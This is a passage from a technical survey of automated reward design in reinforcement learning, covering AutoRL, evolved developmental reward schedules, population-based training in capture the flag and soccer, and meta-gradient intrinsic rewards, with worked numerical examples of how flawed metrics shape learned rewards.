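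Faust and colleagues repeated the searches with two learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh experience. PPO used about 158 million simulated steps per agent on the two Humanoid tasks. At that rate, a full search of 1,000 agents would take roughly 75 years of simulated movement.

The main comparison was with hyperparameter tuning, which did not change the reward and used the same optimization service to adjust settings such as the learning rate and discount factor. AutoRL kept these settings at their defaults.

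| Task metric | AutoRL better than hyperparameter tuning with SAC? | With PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, distance | Yes | No |
| Walker, distance | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid, height from the floor | Yes | No |
| Humanoid, distance | Yes, by 489% | Yes, apparently by 64% |

Both kinds of tuning beat the default settings with the default reward. The gains over hyperparameter tuning were relatively small on the simpler tasks. On Humanoid with SAC, the score was 489 percent higher, or nearly six times as high.

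Some of that gain probably comes from changing the default Humanoid reward, which can be higher for a motionless robot than for one that runs 13.5 metres and falls. An agent with better learning settings but the same reward still has a strong incentive to be cautious. The weights that AutoRL found with SAC were 0.06 for survival and 0.91 for speed. If these weights multiply the default terms, the motionless robot gets about 300 before penalties and the runner about 1,100, so the training reward ranks the two robots in the same order as the metric.

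But AutoRL also did better when the metric was the standard return, the total of the default reward. It beat hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks with SAC, and on Walker and Humanoid with PPO. Because the default reward already matched the metric, the gain must have come from better learning. Faust and colleagues suggest that a different weighting can encourage good decisions earlier in training. In three of the searches for distance or height, the AutoRL agents improved more slowly than the other agents and peaked late, perhaps because the others had become stuck on a mediocre way of moving.

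The weights give some evidence that a search for distance does not encourage flailing, since the search did not lower the effort penalty relative to the reward for speed with either algorithm. With SAC, the weights were 0.99 on effort and 0.91 on speed. With PPO, they were 0.49 and 0.19. This does not prove that the penalty helped, because Faust and colleagues did not test the winning rewards with one weight changed at a time.

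Some weights clearly mean little. For getting up from the floor, the search set the survival weight to 0.97 with SAC and 0.02 with PPO. Episodes in that task never end early, so every agent collects the same survival bonus whatever it does.

### Similar scores, different movements

Faust and colleagues then scored the agents from each search on the metric used in the other, to test whether a simple metric such as distance could replace the carefully weighted standard return. On Humanoid, with both algorithms, the agents chosen for distance went farther than those chosen for standard return. On the other tasks, the two groups did about equally well. The agents chosen for standard return scored highest on that metric in 13 of 16 conditions. Faust and colleagues concluded that simple metrics can yield good agents with less engineering effort.

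The paper's videos complicate that conclusion. One Humanoid chosen for standard return got all the way up, but then kept falling and jumping up again. The one chosen for height rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there. The paper mentions this only briefly, as a difference in style.

The difference matters to someone who wants a robot that stands up, because the first robot cannot stay standing and the second, though stable, never stands. A single number can easily hide this. A robot that spends half its time at 1.4 metres and half at 0.1 metres has an average height of 0.75 metres, the same as one that rests on one knee throughout. A designer who cares about falls would prefer the kneeling robot, and one who needs the robot to reach a shelf might prefer the one that sometimes stands, but the average does not distinguish them.

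Agreement between two metrics is therefore weak evidence that either captures what a designer wants. The cross-evaluation shows that distance and height can often stand in for the standard return, but not that any of the three matches the designer's intent. The videos suggest that neither search for a standing robot fully captured it. Faust and colleagues left for future work searches that keep several objectives separate instead of adding them into one score.

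An experiment with the video game Pong shows how much can depend on the metric. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each candidate reward gave the agent 0 or 1 at each step depending on the ball's region, so there were eight possible rewards. The search trained agents on these rewards and repeatedly eliminated the worst for each of three metrics: points won, points lost, and, as a measure of cooperation, time before either player lost a point.

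When the search selected for losing, the surviving reward was zero everywhere. Its agent had nothing to learn from, and an agent that learns nothing loses almost every point. Several other rewards that the agent failed to learn from scored about as well, and the search broke ties at random. The metric doesn't distinguish an agent that has learned to lose from one that has learned nothing.

To encourage cooperation, a person would probably have rewarded the agent while the ball was between the paddles. The surviving reward function also rewarded the agent when the ball got past the opponent, so in effect the agent only had to keep the ball from getting past its own paddle. This produces long rallies if the opponent is competent. Whether it counts as cooperation depends on what the designer meant by the word.

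### Schedules that change during training

AutoRL keeps the same weights throughout an agent's training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead evolved weights that change over time. The idea came from child development, in which infants first enjoy causing effects, then seek novelty, and as adolescents become especially sensitive to rewards. The training reward at time *t* is

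$$r(t)=r_{\text{task}}+0.003\left[\alpha(t)\,r_{\text{agency}}+\beta(t)\,r_{\text{novelty}}+\gamma(t)\,r_{\text{reactivity}}\right]$$

The agency reward is 1 when an action changes the agent's position, direction or what it carries. The novelty reward is 1/√N on the N-th visit to a state. The reactivity reward is larger the closer the agent is to the goal. Here, γ(t) is a weight, not the discount factor. Each of the three weights changes linearly between five points spread over the training run, so a schedule consists of 15 numbers.

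The tasks were two small mazes. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square. In KeyCorridor, it must open one door, find a key, unlock another door and pick up a ball. The task reward is zero if the agent fails and between 0.1 and 1 if it succeeds, with faster solutions earning more. The outer loop scored each trained agent on this sparse reward alone, averaged over 50 episodes.

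Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba ran four evolutionary algorithms, each with 12 candidates and 15 generations, so a search took up to 180 training runs. Every candidate trained with the same random seed, number 42. A seed fixes the chance events in training, such as the network's starting weights. The best schedule from each search then trained ten new agents, with seeds 42 to 51:

| Training reward | DoorKey, mean ± standard deviation | KeyCorridor, mean ± standard deviation |
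|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.668 ± 0.135 | 0.871 ± 0.094 |
| Schedule from CMA-ES | 0.714 ± 0.139 | 0.902 ± 0.105 |
| Schedule from xNES | 0.672 ± 0.139 | 0.755 ± 0.223 |
| Schedule from DE | 0.730 ± 0.119 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |
| Schedule from L-SHADE | 0.744 ± 0.083 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |

On DoorKey, all four schedules did better on average than the task reward, and the best gained 11.4 percent. The differences are small next to the variation between seeds, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests, noting that ten seeds may be too few. The evolved schedules did not follow the human sequence either, as all began with novelty as the strongest signal.

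Schedules written by hand did much worse. Equal weights scored zero on both tasks, as did a schedule that followed the developmental order, possibly because agents learned to collect the bonuses without ever finishing the maze.

On KeyCorridor, three of the four searches chose a schedule that did worse than no schedule. The searches could set every weight below 0.0001, which leaves the task reward practically unchanged, so the candidates included a reward almost identical to the metric. A search that measured each schedule's value exactly could hardly have done worse than no schedule, so the failures came from how the searches estimated that value. With the DE and L-SHADE schedules, agents scored zero on seven of the ten seeds. These schedules had presumably worked on seed 42 but on few other seeds, an error that comes from choosing the best of many noisy scores.

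The 50 test episodes could not reveal this, because they measured one trained agent more precisely but did not show how another agent would learn from the same reward. The retest also included seed 42, and if that was one of the three successful seeds, the nine new seeds averaged only about 0.2.

AutoRL also trains one agent for each set of weights. Relying on a single run is a bigger problem when the reward has to train new agents, as in AutoRL's second search for navigation networks and the 2026 retest, than when the designer keeps the agent that did well in testing, as in the walking experiments. For KeyCorridor, the best score appeared among the first 12 candidates, and later generations did not improve on it. Testing each of those 12 on several seeds would probably have been a better use of the remaining training runs.

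## 2017 to 2019: population-based training and the capture-the-flag agents

Population-based training (PBT) avoids AutoRL's repeated training from scratch by letting weak agents continue from copies of stronger ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune settings such as the learning rate. A year later, a DeepMind team used it to search for training rewards, and the resulting agents beat strong human players at capture the flag in a 3D video game. The outer loop judged those agents only by whether their team won. The rule for winning never changed, but the opponents came from the same population and kept changing, so the same win rate could reflect different levels of skill at different times.

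### How the algorithm builds a schedule

PBT starts with a group of agents, each with its own random network weights and randomly chosen settings. The reinforcement learning experiments of 2017 used between 10 and 80 agents. The agents then all go through the same cycle, without waiting for one another.

1. The agent trains for a while with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, under its current settings.
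2. The program measures the agent's task metric. In the 2017 experiments, this was the average score over its last ten episodes.
3. After one to ten million steps, the program compares the agent with others. One version picks another agent at random and applies a statistical test to the last ten scores of both. Another version ranks the population and pairs each agent in the bottom 20 percent with a random one from the top 20 percent.
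4. If the other agent is better, the weaker one takes over its network weights and its settings.
5. The program changes the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and the agent goes back to training.

When training ends, the designer keeps the agent with the highest score.

The settings can include the parameters θ of the training reward. Let W stand for an agent's network weights, and step(W, θ) for the weights after one more stretch of training on the reward R_θ. After T stretches, the agent has the weights

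$$W_T=\text{step}(\dots\text{step}(\text{step}(W_0,\theta_1),\theta_2)\dots,\theta_T)$$

AutoRL chooses a single θ, but a search over complete schedules has to choose θ₁ to θ_T together. Ten possible rewards and 20 stretches of training give 10²⁰ schedules. PBT builds a schedule one stretch at a time, without comparing whole schedules. At each comparison it keeps the network and reward that are ahead, then tries a slightly different reward in the next stretch. The schedule is the sequence of rewards used by the final agent and its ancestors.

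A small example from Jaderberg and colleagues shows how a sequence of rewards can succeed when each reward fails alone. The task metric is 1.2 − (x² + y²), which reaches its maximum of 1.2 when x and y are both 0. Two learners start with both values at 0.9. One learner's reward depends only on x and the other's only on y. Training on the first reward brings x to 0 but leaves y at 0.9, for a final score of 0.39. Training on the second brings y to 0 but leaves x at 0.9, for the same score. But if the second learner copies the first one's x and y and continues with its own reward, it can bring y to 0 as well and reach the maximum. PBT did so with two learners that compared scores every four steps. Most of the improvement came from copying, and the small changes to the rewards added little.

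The order of settings also mattered in larger experiments. Agents learning to navigate 3D mazes did worse with settings fixed at the values PBT had reached by the end of training than when PBT changed them along the way. On four Atari games, the settings included the weight of an intrinsic reward, so PBT was already adjusting part of a training reward. With 80 agents, PBT raised the average score to 181 percent of human performance, compared with 147 percent for 80 agents with fixed random settings. PBT also tuned the learning rate and the incentive for random exploration, so the reward may account for only part of this gain.

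PBT keeps whatever is ahead at the moment. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) calls this selection greedy and warns that it can hurt performance later in training, leaving the final network worse than one trained on a good hand-tuned schedule. This doesn't always happen. In 2017, PBT slightly beat a heavily tuned schedule for machine translation. Small populations are more vulnerable because they soon run out of alternatives. With ten agents, PBT did worse than fixed random settings on two of the four Atari games, but with 80 it did better on all four.

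### Copying the behaviour along with the reward

AutoRL trains a new agent on each candidate reward, so a reward can win only if that agent learns well from it. In PBT, a weaker agent copies both the reward and the learned behaviour of a stronger one. PBT therefore uses the task metric to select behaviour directly, and a reward can also spread because its agent is ahead for another reason, such as a lucky discovery.

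Jaderberg and colleagues tested the two effects separately, using 20 agents on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D test environments. Copying only the settings beat fixed random settings on one level, copying only the network weights beat them on two, and copying both beat them on all four. The method seems to need good settings and good weights to spread together, although four levels is a small sample.

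Direct selection of behaviour also means that a flawed metric can spread bad behaviour before any reward has changed to favour it. Suppose a designer scores a population of humanoids on distance, and one learns a flailing run even though its training reward penalizes effort. It travels farther, so other agents copy its network, and soon most of the population may flail. A designer who inspected only the winning reward would see an effort penalty and no sign of the problem. Later experiments found that PBT can bring out incentives that the designers did not want.

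The winning reward is also weaker evidence about what makes a good reward. In the Atari experiments, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. Their last reward worked for a network that had already trained on the earlier rewards, and the procedure doesn't test it on a new agent.

This matters less if the designer needs only one working agent. Robotics researchers have used PBT in simulators that run many copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors. The outer loop tunes the reward function and the learning settings, and copying shifts computation towards agents that have found a promising way to move. A designer who needs a single controller can keep the best agent, but would need to train a new agent with the reward before reusing that reward on a different robot.

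### Thirteen events and one result

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used PBT to train agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play on a randomly generated map. A team scores a capture by carrying the other team's flag to its own base while its own flag is there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent sees the game as a small colour image and chooses one of 540 actions 15 times a second, or 4,500 times in a game.

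The task metric was the probability that the agent's team would win. Agents rewarded only for the result of the game learned nothing. One likely reason is the discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward one minute ahead to about 0.01 percent of its value.

Each agent therefore had an internal reward, a table with one number for each of 13 game events. If ρ_t is the event at step *t* and w_p is the table of agent *p*, the inner and outer loops maximize

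$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,w_p(\rho_t)\right],\qquad J_{\text{outer}}(w_p)=\Pr\left(\text{the team of }\pi_p\text{ wins}\right)$$

The next table lists the events, the points that Quake gives for them by default, and the sign of each agent's starting reward.

| Event | Quake points | Starting sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| Agent picks up the flag | 1 | + |
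| Agent returns its own team's flag | 1 | + |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| Teammate picks up the flag | 0 | + |
| Teammate returns the flag | 0 | + |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | 1 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | 0 | − |
| An opponent tags the agent without the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents capture the flag | 0 | − |
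| Opponents pick up the flag | 0 | − |
| Opponents return the flag | 0 | − |

The starting rewards were between 0.1 and 10 in size, and the search raised or lowered them by 20 percent at a time. Such a step cannot turn a positive number into a negative one, so the search could change how much each event counted but not whether it was rewarded or penalized. In Sorg's fishing experiment, by contrast, the best reward for an agent with a short life penalized what the designer valued most. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) describe the agents as learning from "a single reinforcement signal per match". That is accurate for the outer loop, but the inner loop also relied on the designers' knowledge of which events help a team.

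### One copy-and-perturb step

The population had 30 agents. For each training game, the program picked one agent at random and three others, preferably of similar skill, then divided them into two teams at random. It estimated skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. To decide whether one agent should copy another, it estimated the chances of a team of two copies of agent *i* against two copies of agent *j*. With ψ for an agent's rating, this is

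$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-2(\psi_i-\psi_j)/400}}$$

Suppose agent A has a rating of 1,100 and agent B has 1,200. The difference is −100, so A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24 percent.

Jaderberg and colleagues write that an agent copied the other if its estimated chance of winning was less than 70 percent. Taken literally, this would make an agent with a 60 percent chance copy a weaker opponent, and two equal agents copy each other. But they also call the agent that copies "the losing agent", so they may have meant that the weaker agent copied the stronger one only if the stronger one had at least a 70 percent chance of winning, which leaves the weaker one with 30 percent or less. If A has a 24 percent chance of winning, it copies B on either reading.

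A takes over B's network, internal reward and other settings. Each copied reward value then has a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent. In this invented example, the change affects only the penalty for a capture by the opponents:

| Event | A before | B | A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Agent picks up the flag | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Opponents capture the flag | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.20 |

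A then trains with these values unchanged for 1,000 games, or about 83 hours of play, a period called burn-in. It starts this period with the same behaviour as B. If A's rating later rises above B's, the larger penalty may have made it defend better, but A may also have had a better learning rate or been lucky in training. Whatever the cause, other agents can then copy the −1.20.

The internal reward changed slowly. Each of its 13 values had a 5 percent chance of changing when an agent was copied, so about half of all copies kept the same reward. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, which allowed at most 450 rounds of changes in one line of descent, or about 22 changes to any single value. A schedule could still develop, since four increases of 20 percent are enough to double a value.

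Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The agents defended their home base more often towards the end, as one would expect from the larger penalty. They often followed teammates in the middle of training, then mostly stopped. These changes fit the idea that beginners and experts need different rewards, but they don't prove that the new rewards caused the new behaviour, because the networks, opponents and other settings were changing at the same time.

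### Against human players

Forty people experienced in first-person games took part in five tournaments. After two practice games against scripted players, each person played seven games in random teams of people and agents. They could not communicate and did not know which players were agents. The agents won more often than the strong human players, on maps that none of them had seen. A pair of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. In a survey, participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, a quality the task metric did not measure.

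Some of the agents' advantage, but probably not most of it, came from speed and aim. Agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80 percent of their attempts hit, compared with 48 percent for people. Faster and more accurate tagging raises the win rate, even if the designer is more interested in strategy. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people. The 2019 work also included agents trained to play with a 267-millisecond delay in what they saw. Strong players won 21 percent of games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12 percent.

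Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in a pair of agents that were no longer learning. At first, they always played on the same complex map, which the agents had not seen in training. The testers, who could talk to each other, studied which routes the agents preferred, drew maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. After six hours, they were winning consistently. When the map changed every game, the same approach stopped working. Even after 12 hours of practice, the testers won only 25 percent of games and drew 6.3 percent.

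Training on random maps had prepared the agents for unfamiliar layouts, but not for opponents who spend hours studying their habits on one layout. The map normally changed from game to game, so there was little pressure on the population to discover this strategy or defend against it. A high win rate in training was therefore poor evidence of how the agents would do in a long series on a fixed map, although it was good evidence of how they would do on new maps.

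### How much the internal reward contributed

The final agent combined several innovations. It trained in a population, evolved its internal reward and other settings, and used a network with a fast part, a slow part and a separate memory. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with versions that lacked some of these. One test was a game of "fetch", which is capture the flag without opponents. None of the agents in this comparison had trained on it:

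| Agent | Average flags per game |
|---|---|
| Plays against itself, Quake points as reward | 9 |
| Trains in a population, Quake points as reward | 14 |
| Trains in a population, evolved internal reward | 23 |
| Same, with the two-speed network and memory | 37 |

Only the change from the second row to the third isolates the effect of the evolved reward. The agents in those two rows both trained in populations, used the same type of network and had their other settings tuned by PBT. The evolved reward increased the number of flags from 14 to 23, and the new network then added 14 more. Fetch measures navigation and teamwork rather than the probability of winning, but the complete agent also did better in full-game tournaments than the versions without some of its parts.

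Even the comparison between evolved rewards and Quake points changes more than whether the reward evolves. Quake gives no points for seven of the 13 events, including every event that the agents' starting rewards treated as bad, so an agent trained on Quake points gets no direct penalty when its opponents score. The evolved rewards began with a value for all 13 events, so some of the gain may come from covering more events and not from the search. The published comparison doesn't include a population with random starting rewards that never changed, which would have tested this. It also doesn't include new agents trained throughout on the final evolved reward, which would have shown whether changing the reward during training mattered.

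The experiment clearly shows that agents could learn to win at a high level when trained on a reward other than winning itself, while agents trained on winning alone learned nothing. It is weaker evidence that evolution chose much better reward values than a person could have written, because the only hand-written reward tested was a scoring system for human players, which nobody had designed to teach beginners.

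### A fixed rule for winning, measured against changing opponents

A humanoid's distance means the same in the first hour of a search as in the last. A win rate also depends on the opponent. If 𝒫_t is the population at time *t*, an agent's score is

$$J_t(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{other players}\sim\mathcal{P}_t}\left[\Pr(\text{the team of }\pi\text{ wins})\right]$$

The rule for winning stays fixed, but 𝒫_t changes as the agents learn and copy one another. If an agent stops learning, its score will fall as the others improve. The population's average win rate stays at 50 percent if draws count as half a win, because each team's win is the other's loss. Measuring progress therefore also required players from outside the population, such as scripted players and people.

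For each agent, the other players are part of the environment, so the environment changes as they learn. A reward that is best at game 100,000 may no longer be best at game 400,000, when opponents defend better. This weakens the guarantee from the optimal reward problem, which depends on environments continuing to come from the same distribution.

The metric can be harder to exploit when opponents keep changing, because a trick that beats one generation may fail once other agents learn to counter it. But the population can correct a weakness only if some of its members can exploit it. The testers beat the agents on the fixed map by finding a weakness that the population had not corrected.

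In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used PBT to tune rewards in simulated soccer. They trained 32 agents in two-a-side matches that ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. The internal reward had four terms: scoring, conceding, moving towards the ball, and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. PBT tuned the weights of these terms and, in one version, a separate discount factor for each. An agent copied a randomly chosen opponent if its expected win rate against that opponent fell below 47 percent. It always copied the opponent's network but copied each setting with only 50 percent probability, so it could combine the opponent's behaviour with some of its own reward settings.

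At first the agents chased the ball, because they were rewarded for approaching it. Selection for winning gradually reduced the weight of that reward, which was useful only early in training. The penalty for conceding a goal fell almost to zero and then rose again near the end, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. Passes of more than ten metres became much more common, although the agents received no reward for passing. In a test with the teammate placed on one side or the other, the agents completed 31 passes in 200 trials after 5 billion steps of training, and 132 after 80 billion.

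The tournaments showed how much a team's ranking could depend on its opponents. Liu and colleagues found a cycle among three of ten teams trained with different methods. Team A won or drew 59.7 percent of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1 percent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 percent against A. Yet the Elo ratings placed B first and A fifth, and implied that B should win about 60 percent of its games against A. An Elo rating is a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle, and it changes with the mix of opponents. Adding more teams like C would raise B's rating without any change in how B plays.

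In a reward search, this means a reward can spread because it suits the current mix of opponents. Liu and colleagues therefore evaluated their agents against all three teams in the cycle, with weights chosen so that adding near-copies of one team would not change the result. One agent had the highest Elo rating in a tournament among the newly trained agents, but its results against these three teams were more mixed. A fixed set of varied opponents makes the metric more stable, but it can still miss a strategy that none of them uses.

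### When the score belongs to an individual or a group

In a team game, teammates share the result. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, instead studied two games in which five players collect apples and what is good for one player can harm the group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so players who pick everything quickly leave less for everyone later.

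Each agent's training reward was its own score plus an internal reward from a small neural network with 14 parameters. The network received a running total of each player's recent rewards, so evolution could make an agent value other players' success or react to differences between players' rewards. PBT evolved these networks in a population of 50 agents.

With no internal reward, the five players together scored about zero in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own reward network, and selecting agents by their individual scores, did not improve the result in Cleanup and improved it only moderately in Harvest. An internal reward that makes an agent clean helps the other four, who can spend that time collecting apples. The cleaner scores lower than they do, so selection tends to remove its internal reward.

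Wang and colleagues then evolved the reward networks separately from the agents. In each game, all five players used the same reward network, and the outer loop selected these networks by the group's total score. Groups trained this way did about as well as groups with a reward hand-designed to discourage inequality. The outer loop still copied the players' own networks according to individual scores, so selecting the rewards by group success was enough to change the outcome.

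Much of this result comes from sharing the reward network. If all five players use the same reward, its average score across them is exactly one fifth of the group's total, so it cannot raise its score by helping one player at the expense of the others. The comparison between copies in capture the flag has a similar effect, because an agent's value to its teammate also counts in its favour when the teammate is a copy. Wang and colleagues also got good results with individual selection when they let cooperative agents play mainly with one another, so that cleaners benefited from other cleaners. That method requires researchers to define a reliable measure of cooperation for each game.

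A designer who wanted a productive group in Cleanup but selected individuals by how many apples each one ate would have ended up with an empty field, however accurately the search counted the apples. The group's total is closer to what the designer wants, but it doesn't measure how the players share the apples. Players' scores were generally less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the total was high. A group in which some players clean while others eat can score as well as one in which they take turns, so selecting on the total doesn't favor the fairer arrangement.

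## From 2018: learning rewards with meta-gradients

Evolutionary searches and PBT compare agents' scores, while meta-gradient methods calculate how a small change in each reward parameter would affect the task metric. The reward can therefore be a neural network with thousands of weights, whereas the capture-the-flag agents had rewards with 13 values. But the derivative comes from the metric exactly as the designer wrote it, so an error in the metric affects the search just as the intended goal does.

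### Planning agents came first

The precursor of these methods, which Sorg and colleagues called policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), was for agents that plan instead of learning a policy. The agent uses a model of its environment to look a fixed number of moves ahead. It scores each available action by adding the reward for that action to the best discounted reward that the model predicts afterwards, and it chooses high-scoring actions more often. A slight change in a parameter of the reward changes the scores and therefore the probabilities of the actions. The agent can calculate these changes with a procedure much like planning.

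PGRD estimates from experience how the action probabilities affect the designer's score, and multiplies this estimate by the derivative. The product gives the direction in which to adjust the reward. Earlier searches started a new agent for every candidate reward, but PGRD improves the reward during a single agent's life.

One test used a small foraging grid with three corridors and a model that left out the walls between them. Agents with a fixed reward did poorly at every planning depth. Those that adjusted their reward eventually reached the best possible score, but took more than ten times as long as agents with a correct model. Sorg and colleagues also proved that a reward with a separate entry for every observation and action can compensate for any error in the model. As the theory of the optimal reward problem predicts, adjusting the reward brought no benefit when the model was correct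 and planning was deep enough to reach the food from anywhere.

PGRD converges, but usually to a local optimum, a reward that no small change can improve. It therefore doesn't automatically have the guarantee of an exact search, which is that the chosen reward scores at least as well as the metric itself. Sorg and colleagues started most of their agents with the metric as the reward, so the search began from that baseline.

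### Differentiating through one learning update

A new reward changes a planning agent's behaviour immediately, but it changes a learning agent's behaviour only through updates to the policy. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to learning agents by differentiating through one such update. From here on, θ stands for the policy's parameters, as in most papers on meta-gradients, and η for the parameters of the learned reward.

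A policy-gradient algorithm makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. Suppose the agent took action a_t in state s_t. The update is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,G_\eta(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here α is the step size, and the last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. G_η is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed:

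$$G_\eta(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\left[r(s_i,a_i)+\lambda\,r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\right]$$

The agent trains on the metric's own reward r plus the learned reward r_η, and λ sets the weight of the learned part. The outer loop considers only the metric. Its value after the update is J(θ′), and η affects it only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta')=\nabla_{\theta'}J(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

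The factor ∇J(θ′) is an ordinary policy gradient, computed with the metric's rewards. The other factor follows from the update rule. The old parameters θ and the metric's rewards drop out, because the method treats them as independent of η, which leaves

$$\nabla_\eta\theta'=\alpha\lambda\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The program plays an episode, updates the policy, computes the meta-gradient and moves η a small step along it. Then it plays the next episode with the new policy and reward.

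### An intended action and a trick

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, A and B. It picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The learned reward is η for A and 0 for B, and η also starts at 0. The step size is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent trains on the learned reward alone.

The expected reward is pη. Its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p)η, or 0.25η, so the update gives θ′ = 0.25η. The derivative of θ′ with respect to η is therefore 0.25.

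If the metric assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, its expected value is the new probability of A, whose derivative with respect to θ′ is also 0.25. The meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. It is positive, so the search starts to reward A.

Suppose instead that A is the intended action and still scores 1, but B is an unintended trick that scores 1.2. Moving probability from B to A now lowers the metric, whose derivative is 0.25 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.05. The meta-gradient is −0.05 × 0.25 = −0.0125, so the search starts to penalize the intended action. With an outer step size of 1, η becomes −0.0125, and the next policy update lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.499. Later updates keep lowering it for as long as B scores higher.

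In general, if the metric assigns rewards m_A and m_B, the starting meta-gradient is 0.0625 × (m_A − m_B), which does not depend on what the designer intended. Adding the metric's reward to the training reward, as Zheng and colleagues did, changes these numbers slightly but not their signs.

The effect also depends on how often the agent tries the trick. If the agent already chose A 99 percent of the time, the meta-gradient would be about −0.00002, more than 600 times smaller. A flaw in the metric can therefore have almost no effect on the reward for a long time, until the agent starts to explore the trick.

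### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 15 Atari games, with 50 million training steps and five runs per game. On all 15, agents with a learned reward beat agents that used only the game's reward, and on nine the gain was more than ten percent on a scale that relates scores to human play. On 13 games, they also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. The learned rewards varied with the situation, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions.

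The comparison gave the new method some advantage. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and several values of another setting, then reported the best result. They kept the ordinary agents at their default settings and tuned the survival bonus on only two games. Some of the smaller gains may come from picking the best result for each game. Tuning also requires extra training runs, although each reward search in principle needs only one.

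The outer loop did not optimize exactly the score that the paper reports, either. Training limited each change in the game score to between −1 and 1, so in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a dot for 10 points counted as much as eating a ghost for 200. The discount factor also made later rewards count for less. The game scores still rose, but a learned reward can match the game's scoring only as closely as this simplified signal allows.

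The other experiments used five simulated robots whose rewards arrived in one sum every 20 steps. A learned reward, which could provide a signal at every step, improved results on four robots and made them worse on Ant. Zheng and colleagues used the same settings for all five, so selection is less of a concern here. Agents trained with only the learned reward did about as well as agents trained with both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The network had evidently stored much of the information an agent needs to move forward.

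### Short-horizon bias and gradient error

The one-update meta-gradient evaluates a reward by the policy's performance after the next update, so it undervalues rewards whose benefits come later. Wu and others called this problem short-horizon bias in 2018. For example, the 2009 agent practised opening boxes before any food appeared in them. Until food appears, the metric is zero, so the meta-gradient is also zero and cannot produce a reward for opening boxes. The exhaustive search found such a reward because it scored each candidate over the agent's complete life.

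*Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows the same limit in another way. Following the one-update meta-gradient amounts to aligning two policy gradients, one from the learned reward and one from the metric, and the paper's method directly reduces the angle between them. A reward therefore does well if it pushes the policy in the direction the metric already pushes it. Aligning the gradients can make a delayed signal more frequent, but it gives little credit to a reward that at first leads the agent away from points. The paper presents a theorem that this procedure solves the whole outer problem, but the proof considers only a single update.

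The way a program estimates the gradient can also make it wrong. The derivation requires a new episode with the updated policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the change in action probabilities. Chance events in that episode then affect both factors of the product.

In the example with the trick, this can reverse the sign of the estimate. If the agent chooses B, it collects no η, so the episode contributes nothing to the derivative of θ′. If it chooses A, both factors are 0.5 and the metric is 1, so the estimate is 0.25. The agent chooses A half the time, so the average estimate is +0.125, although the true value is −0.0125.

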